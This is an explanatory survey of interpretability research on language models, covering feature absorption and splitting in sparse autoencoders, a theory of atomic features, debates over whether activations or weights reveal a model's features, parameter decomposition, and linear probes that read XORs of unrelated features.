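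In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on data built from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child, as predicted. Looser relationships led to partial absorption. If the parent's strength varied a little, the parent latent typically had a strength of 0.22 instead of 1 when the child was present. If the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, its strength was typically 0.67. Absorption also appeared in an SAE that limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their total strength.

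### Measuring absorption

To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Take the latent that best identifies a letter, and add further latents as long as each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for ordinary splitting.
2. Find the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are inactive.
3. For each such word, estimate the effect of removing each active latent on the model's preference for the correct letter. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 to the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
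4. Divide the number of cases by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or fewer active latents per word, and showed no clear pattern across layers. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent is weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter from the word to the end of the prompt. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, therefore measures how much each latent contributes along the probe direction instead of removing latents. This works in later layers, but it no longer shows directly that the model uses the absorbed direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders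 for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar measure to families of concepts as well as letters.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change which first letter the model gives for a word. They set the latent for the true letter to zero and gave the latent for another letter its usual strength. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this often made the model answer with the new letter, but the edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would help explain this unevenness, because setting the "starts with S" latent to zero has no effect on "short", where it is already zero.

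### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective to protect general features. The latents have a fixed order, and the loss sums the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries: the first m₁ latents, the first m₂, and so on up to all of them. The early latents therefore have to reconstruct activations without the later ones.

Suppose the smallest dictionary in the "short" example contains only the parent latent. If the parent is inactive on "short", this dictionary reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If the parent is active, the error is 1. Full absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by about 0.59λ but adds 1 to the error, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above roughly 1.7. A penalty that high would shrink a lone feature of strength 1 to about 0.15. Slight absorption can still lower the loss, because when δ is small it adds only δ² to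 the error and reduces the penalty by close to λδ.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests this on a toy model whose features form a tree. An ordinary SAE absorbed parent features into their children, and a Matryoshka SAE did not. *HiPACE* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the change but must also assume that the first latent lines up with the parent. Activating the child's latent is then worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the sparsity penalty, so too strong a penalty would lose the child instead of the parent.

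*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) reports that Matryoshka SAEs show substantially less absorption and splitting than other designs on Gemma 2 2B. But their latents can still be redundant or combine several features, and they vary between training runs. Martin-Linares and Ling looked for a stable core by training repeatedly and keeping the latents that contributed most to the model's next-word predictions. After seven rounds with about 65,000 latents, 197 were in both of the last two selections. Each round started with the previous selection's encoder directions copied and frozen, so this shows that the 197 stayed useful, but not that separate runs would rediscover them.

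### A theory of atomic features

Matryoshka SAEs favour general features by design. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that this may be unnecessary, because a large enough ordinary SAE should find parents and children alike. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. Their postulate is that the vector v(t) that a model computes for any text t is exactly

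v(t) = z₁(t)a₁ + z₂(t)a₂ + … + z_M(t)a_M

where the directions aᵢ have length one, the strengths zᵢ are never negative, and at most K of them are non-zero for any text. The directions must also be distinct enough that, for some constant γ > 0, any combination of up to 2K of them with coefficients c has a length of at least γ‖c‖. This guarantees that two different sets of K strengths never produce the same vector. Peng and colleagues call the features zᵢ atomic.

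Their first theorem says that this dictionary is unique in a certain sense. Suppose a rival dictionary, with its own limit on active features, also reconstructs every vector exactly. The rival must be the atomic dictionary in a different order if any of these holds:

- it has the same size M and the same limit K;
- it has a limit below K;
- it has fewer than M directions and a limit below 2K.

A smaller rival therefore has to use at least twice as many features on some texts. The proof links each atom to the rival directions needed to rebuild it. It shows that if the rival's limit is below 2K, every atom can be paired with its own direction, so the rival must have at least as many directions as there are atoms.

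The theorem also needs a richness condition. For every set of K atoms, the strengths that occur on texts using no other atoms must not all fit inside a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. With K = 2, for instance, the strengths of blue and square must not all lie on a finite number of lines in the plane.

The theorem's conclusion can fail without this condition. Three colours and three shapes make six atoms with K = 2, yet a dictionary of nine coloured shapes reconstructs everything with one active latent. This is possible because the data isn't rich. Blue and square always have equal strength, so all blue squares lie on one line, and nothing is both blue and red. Parent and child features break the condition too. If a set of atoms includes "short" but not "starts with S", then "short" has zero strength on every text that uses only that set. The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't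 cover the features that split and get absorbed.

Real SAEs may have far fewer latents than there are atoms, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, says that they should still find the most common atoms. Let pᵢ be the share of texts on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. An SAE with m latents, the correct limit K and an error within a constant factor of the best possible recovers atom i whenever

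pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. To recover an atom means to have a latent with nearly the same direction that is active on nearly the same texts. The theorem assumes that each atom occurs often enough without any given other atom, and that strengths vary freely between 0 and 1.

The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers a number of atoms that grows only with the square root of m, the number of latents. For 4,096 latents, that is about 64 atoms, up to an unknown constant factor. In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recover a much larger fraction.

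A third theorem covers hierarchies in which every active parent feature comes with exactly one of two child features. If such a family is common enough, the SAE should have three separate latents, one for the parent and one for each child, each active on nearly the same texts as its feature. Unlike the recovery principle, this theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the latents' directions.

### Tests on two embedding models

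Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from each model. They allowed more latents to be active in larger SAEs, from 32 up to 128.

If SAEs recover the most common atoms first, many directions in a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues counted a direction as persistent if it matched a direction in every larger SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also trained some Gemini SAEs again, changing only the random seed.

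| Latents in the SAE | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in a same-sized SAE with another seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of features persist at 4,096 latents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger SAEs simply replace general features with narrower ones. At 32,768 latents, persistence for Gemini is 48.5%, not far below the agreement between two SAEs of the same size. But that agreement also means nearly half of the directions in an SAE of that size depend on the seed. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

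The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the atoms that are common in both. In SAEs with 16,384 latents, each trained on one of five collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions had a match in an SAE trained on another collection. Principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%. Some collections overlapped, which probably raised the higher SAE figures, but the overlap was the same for the principal components.

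Peng and colleagues studied hierarchies using the first one and two letters of 200,000 words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. They found the single latent that best identified each category and scored it on held-out examples. Average scores at every level were highest for SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. They also extracted 114,762 parent-child pairs from the largest Gemini SAE by looking for latents that are usually active when a narrower latent is. One chain leads from food to potatoes to hash browns.

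### Losing and regaining the letter A

Some parent features disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and came back in larger ones. For each beginning, the table gives the share of words on which a latent was active in the Gemini SAEs.

| Latents in the SAE | Latent for | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | a- | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | a- | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | ab- | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
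| 131,072 | a- | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | ab- | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

With 2,048 latents, the best latent for words beginning with A misses most of those beginning with ab-, ap- and as-, which have their own latents. With 131,072 latents, a general latent for A again covers these three groups as well as the other A words, and the narrower latents exist alongside it.

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", their term for learned directions that mix several atoms. For example, a parent feature "pet" might have the children "dog" and "cat". If an SAE has only one latent for this family, that latent represents mostly "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat" mixed in, and is active for all pets. With two latents, the best solution is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent covers pets in general. With three, the SAE can represent the parent and both children separately.

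The measured directions are consistent with this. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the direction for ab- is roughly 0.85 times the "ab-" atom plus 0.36 times the "a-" atom. The atoms are stand-ins taken from the largest SAE, so this calculation treats that SAE's latents as pure by definition. Better evidence is that the median cosine similarity between the directions for different word beginnings that start with A falls from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, as expected if those directions no longer all contain a share of "a-".

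The SAEs with larger dictionaries were also allowed more active latents. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs 128 active latents as well, the A latent was no longer lost. They conclude that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. This agrees with Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption is worse in sparser SAEs, and with the claim in *Sparse but Wrong* that most commonly used SAEs have too low a limit. But it makes the return of the A latent weaker evidence that larger dictionaries help. Chanin and colleagues had judged, from SAEs with up to about 65,000 latents trained on a language model's internal activations, that adjusting size or sparsity would not be enough to remove absorption. The embedding results don't refute that, since they concern different models and larger dictionaries.

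### Are there canonical units after all?

Leask and colleagues concluded from stitching and meta-SAEs that SAEs do not find canonical units. Peng and colleagues interpret the same kind of evidence differently. They suggest that the novel latents in larger SAEs are rarer atoms that the smaller SAEs had too few latents to represent. They also suggest that a decomposable latent, like the one for Einstein, is a molecule made of several atoms, which should break up in an SAE with enough latents and a loose enough limit on how many can be active at once.

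The persistence results partly support this reading, since they show that the differences between dictionaries are far from arbitrary, at least for common features. But canonical units must also be complete and atomic, and persistence establishes neither. A common enough combination might have a latent in every dictionary, and so persist without being atomic. Peng and colleagues test the postulate only through its consequences, and other theories could also predict that SAEs trained in the same way on similar data learn similar latents for common features. The paper provides computer-checked proofs of the theorems, so doubts should focus on whether real models meet the assumptions.

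### Deleting a child feature

For parents and children, the directions are not unique even if the postulate is true. Let i be a parent and j its child. Then for any number λ,

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

The right-hand side describes the same activation with a stronger parent and a different direction for the child. If λ is zero or positive, both features are active on the same texts as before, because the child never occurs without the parent. Peng and colleagues therefore treat these versions as equivalent, although they are not equivalent for editing.

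Suppose the parent's direction is (1, 0) with strength 3, and the child's is (0, 1) with strength 2, so the activation is (3, 2). Deleting the child gives different results for different values of λ:

| λ | Parent's part | Child's part | After deleting the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 along (1, 0) | 2 along (0, 1) | (3, 0) |
| 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 along (1, 0) | 2 along (−1, 1) | (5, 0) |

At λ = 0, the deletion does not change the reading along the parent direction. At λ = 1, it raises that reading from 3 to 5. In general, (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ remains after the deletion, and the right λ cannot be determined from the activations or from when the features are active.

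Replacing one child with another is safer. If λ is the same for both children and the new child gets the old one's strength, the terms in λ cancel, and the edit adds zⱼ times the difference between the two original child directions. But the identity allows a different λ for each child, and then the edit also adds an arbitrary multiple of the parent direction.

Absorption is the same identity with a negative λ. At λ = −1, the activation (3, 2) splits into a parent part of 1 along (1, 0) and a child part of 2 along (1, 1), and deleting the child leaves (1, 0). When parent and child have equal strength, the parent's part is zero, as with "short". Peng and colleagues exclude negative values by assuming that a child is sometimes stronger than its parent, in which case a negative λ would make the parent's strength negative. An SAE's training objective may favour one λ over another. With directions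 of length one, the total strength in the example is 7.83 at λ = 1, 5 at λ = 0 and 3.83 at λ = −1, so a penalty on total strength favours absorption. A limit on the number of active latents doesn't distinguish between λ = 1 and λ = 0. Neither the penalty nor the limit depends on how the network uses the features.

Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" latent in two ways, and their results show that the choice can matter in a language model. Removing the whole latent took away much of the model's evidence that the word starts with S, while removing only the part at right angles to the S direction left the answer almost unchanged. Either removal could be described as deleting "short". The experiment could distinguish them because Gemma's later layers use the activation. Peng and colleagues did no editing experiments, and the embeddings they studied are the final output of their models,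 so no later layers could provide a reason to prefer one value of λ. They suggest testing the theory next on activations inside language models.

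## An elephant as a sum of attributes: what later layers read

Gemma's later layers read a word's first letter from a single direction. Other computations might read the same activation along different directions and so divide it into different units. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, illustrated this with an imaginary language model that represents a thousand animals in fifty dimensions. Each dimension stands for an attribute, such as size, furriness or tail length. "Elephant" is a particular combination of values for these attributes, so it is a derived feature with no separate direction.

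The model contains many circuits, parts of the network that each do one job. Some look up facts about particular animals. Others use the attributes, for example to infer that a furry animal may bother people with allergies. Circuits that have nothing to do with animals may also use the direction for size, since houses and economies have sizes too.

### One activation, two circuits

Four attributes are enough to show the problem. Each entry of the activation is ½ if the animal has the attribute and −½ if it doesn't. The last two columns give the outputs of two circuits.

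| Animal | Grey | Big | Furry | Mammal | Size circuit | Mouse circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Rabbit | ½ | −½ | ½ | ½ | −½ | 0 |
| Bear | −½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Parrot | −½ | −½ | −½ | −½ | −½ | 0 |

The size circuit copies the second entry. The mouse circuit stores the supposed fact that elephants are afraid of mice. It computes

2 × ReLU(e · x − ½)

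where e = (½, ½, −½, ½) is the elephant's own activation. The product e · x is 1 for an elephant. It is at most ½ for any animal that differs in even one attribute, so the circuit responds only to the whole set.

"Elephant" fails the first test of a primitive unit because it splits into four attributes with nothing left over. A meta-SAE might miss this split in the fifty-attribute model, where any four attributes account for only 8% of the squared length if all fifty contribute equally. "Elephant" passes the second test for the mouse circuit but fails it for the size circuit. The activation (0.7, 0.3, −0.5, 0.5) also gives e · x = 1, so the mouse circuit's output stays the same, but the size circuit's output drops from 0.5 to 0.3. The editing test also gives a mixed result, because removing the component along e turns off the mouse circuit but also sets the size circuit's output to zero.

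A dictionary that includes both the animals and the attributes counts the activation twice. "Elephant" at strength 1 already accounts for the whole activation, x, and so do the four attributes at their usual values, so together they give 2x. Halving every strength fixes the sum, but then the dictionary lists "elephant" at ½ when the mouse circuit reads 1, and "big" at ¼ when the size circuit reads ½. In a diagram of the computation, half of the mouse circuit's input would appear to come from "elephant" and the other half from the attributes.

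Bushnaq concludes that features can each lie along a direction, and circuits can read each one with a dot product, even if the features don't form a dictionary for the activations. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) make a related distinction between linear representation, where features are embedded linearly in activations, and linear accessibility, where a linear readout can recover them. In the elephant model, all the animals and attributes are linearly accessible, but the activations can't be written as a single sum that contains them all at the values the circuits read.

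Using only attribute features or only animal features is also awkward. A circuit for elephant facts needs fifty connections if the only features are fifty attributes, and the size circuit needs a thousand if the only features are a thousand animals. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a very cute rabbit is easiest to describe as "rabbit" plus a little extra "cute", which uses both kinds.

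### Does the model have a notion of an elephant?

David Chanin, the first author of *A is for Absorption*, objected that the animals in this model are sets of attributes that often occur together. The attributes would then be the real base units, and "elephant" would be a combination like "blue square". The model could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. In the four-attribute version, rhinos have the same activation as elephants because they are also big, grey, hairless mammals. Chanin thought that a true elephant feature would need a label direction, separate from the attributes, that stays the same for a small, pink or furry elephant.

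Bushnaq replied that a model can still represent an unusual elephant, such as a tiny one. If an elephant vector of length one is made up of fifty equal attributes, it has about 0.14 of each. Adding "tiny" at strength 1 lowers the elephant reading from 1 to 0.86, so a circuit for elephant facts can still respond, while the size reading changes from 0.14 to −0.86. Bushnaq conceded that a model can change only around √50, or seven, attributes at once in this way, but said that a model with random feature directions would face a similar limit.

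He accepted calling the attributes base units, but thought this would not help people understand the circuits that read whole animals. He argued that neurons are base units in the same sense, and that describing a network in terms of neurons explains little. He also thought the example would still hold if each animal had a label. Suppose each animal has fifty attribute entries and another fifty random entries that identify it. A dictionary of labels and attributes could then reconstruct the activation, but a circuit that reads the full elephant direction would still connect to the label and to all fifty attributes.

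### Adding a Scrabble score

Adam Newgas sided with Chanin and proposed a test. Suppose someone fine-tunes the model, training it further on a small new dataset, to represent the Scrabble score of each animal's name. The new data contain nothing about animals' fears, so the mouse circuit still uses the old list of attributes, while circuits that form during fine-tuning use a longer list that includes the Scrabble score. An interpretability tool that had labeled the old list "elephant" would have trouble describing the new model.

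In the four-attribute version, the score becomes a fifth entry. "Elephant" is worth 13 points and "rhino" 8, so the new entry is ½ for elephants and −½ for rhinos. The old circuit ignores this entry, so it gets 1 for both animals and treats rhinos as elephants. A new circuit can use a different direction for "elephant", (½, ½, −½, ½, ½), which gives 1.25 for elephants and 0.75 for rhinos, so a threshold can separate them.

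Newgas contrasted this with a model that retains some notion of an elephant after one removes every fact about elephants. Old and new circuits would both read that remaining notion, whatever else they read. He concluded that a model without it has "no fundamental notion of an elephant", even though the combination of attributes is special to some circuits.

Bushnaq answered that ordinary models could drift in the same way. Fine-tuning might add features that overlap with the elephant direction, and the model might then rotate that direction slightly to reduce interference. Old circuits would still read the original direction, while new circuits would read the rotated one. He thought a good tool should report two related but different features in either case.

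The old and new elephant directions are similar, which supports Bushnaq to some extent. Their cosine similarity is 0.89 with four attributes and 0.99 with fifty, so most old and new circuits would still agree on most animals. But Newgas's test catches something that a single intervention would miss, since a feature can act as one quantity for an existing circuit without staying the same quantity for circuits that form later. In the imaginary model, "elephant" is a unit for the mouse circuit but not for the size circuit. Nobody in the discussion ran the experiment, and whether language models represent animals this way is an empirical question.

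### Features of the activations and features of the model

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Bilal Chughtai and Bushnaq argue more broadly that the features of a model's activations may differ from the features of the model itself, and they give several reasons. Features of the activations are those that give the shortest description of the activations at a layer. Features of the model are those that give the simplest diagram of its whole computation, with the fewest connections. Methods such as SAEs, which decompose one layer's activations in isolation, search for features of the activations.

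The activations may contain patterns that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats the two numbers as unrelated. An analysis of the activations would find the curve because it is in the data, even though the model doesn't use it. A model might also use a pattern but divide it differently than an SAE does. If the activations lie on a curve in ten dimensions, an SAE with 500 latents might cut it into 500 short segments, while later layers use only 100 directions, with finer detail only where their computations require it.

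Computation can also leave by-products. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a layer that approximates x² by combining ten neurons. Three are enough to get the right answer for whole numbers from 0 to 3:

x² = ReLU(x) + 2 × ReLU(x − 1) + 2 × ReLU(x − 2)

For x = 3, the neurons hold (3, 2, 1), and their sum weighted by (1, 2, 2) is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. For x = 2, they hold (2, 1, 0) and the weighted sum is 4. If the next layer uses only this sum, then (1, 2, 2) is the only direction that affects later computation. The outgoing weights contain this direction, but the activations alone don't distinguish it from other directions. Here the derived quantity x² is the model's feature, and the three neuron values are intermediate steps in computing it.

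In such a small network, one can look at the outgoing weights. But a layer with 40,000 neurons might compute 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons. These groups of neurons would overlap, and an SAE could return many directions that seem to make sense but are by-products of the computation.

### Eighteen features or eighty-one

Coloured shapes are another of their examples, since an SAE may prefer combined latents even if later layers read colour and shape separately. Chughtai and Bushnaq don't claim that SAEs always do this. In the comments they gave a counterexample with two sets of nine features, where three features from each set are active at a time:

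| Dictionary | Latents | Active on each input |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 9 + 9 = 18 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| One latent for each pair | 9 × 9 = 81 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

Here the separate dictionary has fewer active latents than the dictionary of pairs, unlike in the case of one colour and one shape, so a well-tuned SAE should learn the 18 separate features. But the model might still use the 81 pairs, for instance because later computations need them. An SAE trained on a single layer cannot show whether the model uses the separate features or the pairs, because the model need not use the sparsest description.

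The counterexample depends on how one measures sparsity. Suppose all the features have strength 1 and directions at right angles, and each pair's latent points halfway between its two features. The nine active pair latents can then rebuild the activation with a strength of √2/3 each. Their total strength is 4.24, compared with 6 for the separate features, so a penalty on total strength would still favour the pairs. Three pairs that share no features, at strength √2 each, could also rebuild the activation, although an SAE's encoder might not reliably select three such pairs for every input. This makes sparsity an even worse guide to the model's features, because two common measures of it can favour different dictionaries for the same activations.

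### Measuring effects on later layers

One commenter thought that much of this was less serious than the title suggested. If an SAE finds "blue square" and "blue circle", a researcher can measure how each latent affects later features. If both have the same effect on some circuit, while "red square" and "red circle" have none, the circuit evidently responds to blue. The commenter also doubted that the combined latents misrepresent the model, since it doesn't use human concepts in the first place. They saw interpretability as a kind of translation, and thought that learning which concepts a model represents would be a large achievement even without knowing how the model divides them up.

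Measuring effects also helps identify latents for patterns in the data that the model ignores, since these latents should have little effect on the output. Some training methods take effects into account during training. An end-to-end SAE learns a dictionary that preserves the network's final output, and a transcoder learns a sparse replacement for a layer's computation instead of reconstructing the activations at one point.

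The reply was that one could say the same about neurons. An activation's individual entries represent it perfectly, which no SAE does, and with enough information about later layers one could work out every feature from them. But then it would be the information about later layers that identified the features. Chughtai and Bushnaq regard this as conceding their point, which was only that activations are not enough on their own. They also doubt that end-to-end SAEs and transcoders solve every problem they describe, and accept that their argument is not decisive.

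The commenter is right that "blue square" is much easier to interpret than a neuron that responds to many unrelated things. Whether concepts come separately or combined may not matter much for finding out which ones a model represents, but it matters more for editing. Removing "blue square" from the activation for a blue square removes both properties, so a researcher who wants to change only the colour needs to know that later layers read it separately.

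### Where the directions lie

Even an ideal dictionary could leave out part of what later layers use. Jake Mendel imagines an SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly and has an accurate description for every latent. Someone who had only those descriptions and assigned each one a random direction would get a less useful activation space than the original. For example, he cites the finding by Engels and colleagues that the days of the week lie in order on a circle. A list of seven separate features does not include that order.

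In the elephant model, too, the positions of the thousand animal directions allow one circuit to read size from all of them with a single dot product. If the directions were random, the circuit would have to store each animal's size separately. Mendel notes that sharing the SAE's decoder matrix would preserve the positions but explain no more than sharing the model's weights would.

It is unclear how common such arrangements are. A co-author of the work on circular features said they had examined about 2,000 clusters of latents in the language model Mistral 7B, and only those for the days of the week and the months of the year were clearly interesting. He acknowledged that they might have missed other structure by inspecting two-dimensional plots of the clusters.

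In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind questions whether features are always the right place to start. He accepts the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis but doubts the strong version, and he also doubts that each direction has one meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both of the claims he doubts were true, a large enough catalogue of features would fully describe a model, and one could check the model's safety by going through the list.

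Smith gives the example of a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. It has a simple role in the computation but does not correspond to any property of the input, so the texts that activate it would reveal little about it. He also found SAE latents in small language models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Their strongest activations across a larger collection of text suggested a narrower meaning, but in the circuit he was studying they still tracked grammatical number. He concludes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which may vary between circuits.

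A network may have some knowledge that no feature represents. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls such knowledge tacit. For example, a network that plays chess might move knights correctly by using many small heuristics, without any direction that represents the rule. Circuits might then be more fundamental than features, which they only sometimes produce.

### Decomposing the weights

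Bushnaq drew a similar practical conclusion, which was to find the circuits first and then look at which directions they read and write. Since the weights determine the whole computation, one could try to split them into simple parts. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which he helped develop, looks for a set of weight components that meet three conditions:

1. The components add up to the original weights.
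2. On each input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
3. Each component is simple, in the sense that it reads and writes along few directions.

In the four-attribute example, the weights that feed the two circuits form a matrix with two rows, (0, 1, 0, 0) for size and (½, ½, −½, ½) for mice. Many pairs of parts add up to this matrix, but the second condition favours splitting it into these rows. For a bear, the size component alone gives the correct output, because the mouse circuit is off with or without its own weights. A split that mixed the rows would generally need both parts to give that output. The decomposition therefore recovers "big" and "elephant" as directions that the model reads, and the two don't have to add up to the activation.

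The method is named after attributions, which are estimates of how much each component affects the output. A successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, does not use these estimates. It splits each weight matrix into parts that each read one direction and write one direction, and it trains small functions to predict which parts matter for a given input. During training, it randomly weakens the parts predicted not to matter and checks that the output stays the same. This is close to the second test of a primitive unit, because it identifies what the network reads by intervening on the computation.

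Both methods were first demonstrated in 2025 on toy networks with known mechanisms, a much easier task than decomposing a large language model. A participant in the elephant discussion called the approach underrated but was unsure it would work.

Weights alone also don't reveal what a direction means. A reader of the argument about activations pointed out that two classifiers with identical weights could be safe or unsafe depending on the data they classify, so we have to know what that data is to assess them. The row (0, 1, 0, 0) shows that a circuit uses the second entry, but we have to run the network on bears and rabbits to learn that this entry represents size.

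## The XOR of two unrelated features: what a probe can find

Researchers often learn what a direction means by running a linear probe on inputs with known properties. But probes can find features that no later layer seems to need. In January 2024, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, trained probes to read the exclusive-or (XOR) of unrelated features, such as whether a text names Alice and whether it contains "not". The probes were almost always right, though he had expected them to fail.

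### Why XOR needs a third direction

| a | b | a AND b | a OR b | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an activation holds only a and b, each along its own direction. A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b and outputs 1 if the result exceeds a threshold t. With both weights at 1, a threshold of 1.5 gives AND and a threshold of 0.5 gives OR.

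No choice of weights and threshold gives XOR. The two middle rows require w₁ > t and w₂ > t, so w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The top row requires t ≥ 0, so 2t ≥ t and therefore w₁ + w₂ > t. But the bottom row requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ t. A probe can match XOR in at most three of the four rows, as OR does, which gives 75% accuracy if the rows are equally common.

A probe can read a XOR b if the network has a third direction, besides those for a and b, that stores XOR, AND or OR. The toy network that gave "blue square" its own direction stored an AND. A stored OR also works because a XOR b equals 2(a OR b) − a − b. So XOR is readable in a network that computes AND or OR for some other use, even if it never computes XOR itself.

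### Alice, Bob and "not"

Rohin Shah had suggested that language models often represent the XOR of two features they already represent, though he had not claimed this for arbitrary features. In response, Marks tested the stronger claim that models do this for arbitrary features, which he called the representation of arbitrary XORs. He said that a model "linearly represents" a feature if some linear probe reads it accurately, though he would normally also require the model to use the direction the probe finds.

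His data came from 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and 1,500 negated versions. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement had three features: whether it began with Alice, whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He recorded the activation of LLaMA-2-13B at layer 14 on the final full stop, trained probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%.

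The probes for XORs were perfect or nearly perfect on the test data. Marks then subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement, and the average of the other statements from each of those, so that a probe could no longer detect "not" itself. The probe for Alice XOR "not" still worked. He got similar results when he moved the name to the end, and when he added "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed" to random text. A model has no obvious reason to compute whether exactly one of "true" and "banana" is present.

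With 2,400 training examples and 5,120 numbers per activation, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels, so only test accuracy matters. *Language Models as Models of Language*, a 2024 review, warns that even high test accuracy may not show that a model represents a feature, and recommends control tasks. As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each parameter matrix of a copy of LLaMA-2-13B, which destroys what the model learned but preserves many of the weights' statistical properties. Probes on this copy could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they did no better on the XOR of the two than the 75% that an OR probe reaches.

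Some probes on the shuffled copy scored below 50%, which puzzled readers. The likely cause was the small, balanced dataset. Suppose five of ten statements about India are true. If the training set contains all five true statements and three false ones, a probe may learn to associate "India" with true, and it will be wrong about the two remaining statements, which are both false. Marks later repeated the test with 10,000 inputs to check this.

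### Why the result threatens probes

If b is always 0 in the training data, a and a XOR b have the same value in every training example, so the data cannot distinguish a probe for a from a probe for a XOR b. Suppose a, b and their XOR have perpendicular directions of equal strength. The two training classes then differ equally along the a direction and the XOR direction, so the probe learns the sum of these two directions. The fourth column below shows the probe's readings, with a threshold of 1.

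| a | b | a XOR b | Reading with equal strengths | Reading with a twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The probe separates the training cases perfectly. Once b is 1, both readings are exactly at the threshold, so accuracy falls to 50%. This would happen even if b were unrelated to the task. For example, a sentiment probe trained only on film reviews would be useless on product reviews, because "is about films" never varied in training. In practice, probes often transfer reasonably well to new kinds of data like this, so equal strengths can't be the usual case.

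Marks and Shah both thought basic features might be more salient than their XORs. In the last column, a has strength 2 and XOR has strength 1. The training classes differ by 2 along the a direction and by 1 along the XOR direction, so the probe computes 2 × 2a + (a XOR b), with a threshold of 2.5. It classifies every row correctly. In general, if a has strength s and XOR has strength r, the gap between the two classes is s² + r² in training and s² − r² when b flips, so even a modest difference in salience helps the probe considerably.

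Marks argued that unequal salience would only reduce the problem. Shah replied that such a probe might still classify every input correctly, with slightly less confidence. The outcome depends on noise. If each entry of the activation has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the probe in the last column is wrong about 1% of the time in training and 9% of the time after b flips. A probe that read only the a direction would be wrong about 2% of the time in both cases.

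One of Marks's own truth probes, trained on Alice's statements, worked well on Bob's, but transfer from ordinary statements to negated ones was much worse. This poor transfer is expected if the probe picked up a strong "true XOR not" direction, although other differences between the two kinds of sentence could also explain it.

### Evidence from principal components

Marks compared the features' salience using principal components, which are ranked by how much the data vary along them. "Not" lay along the first component and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR was visible only from about the sixth onwards. So the XOR direction carried less variance than either of its parts.

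One reader doubted that the difference was large enough to explain why probes transfer so well, but said the plots were hard to judge because the XOR classes still overlapped in them. The ranking also depends on the dataset, since the presence of "not" varies much more when half the statements are negated than in ordinary text. This evidence is suggestive and covers only one pair of features in one model.

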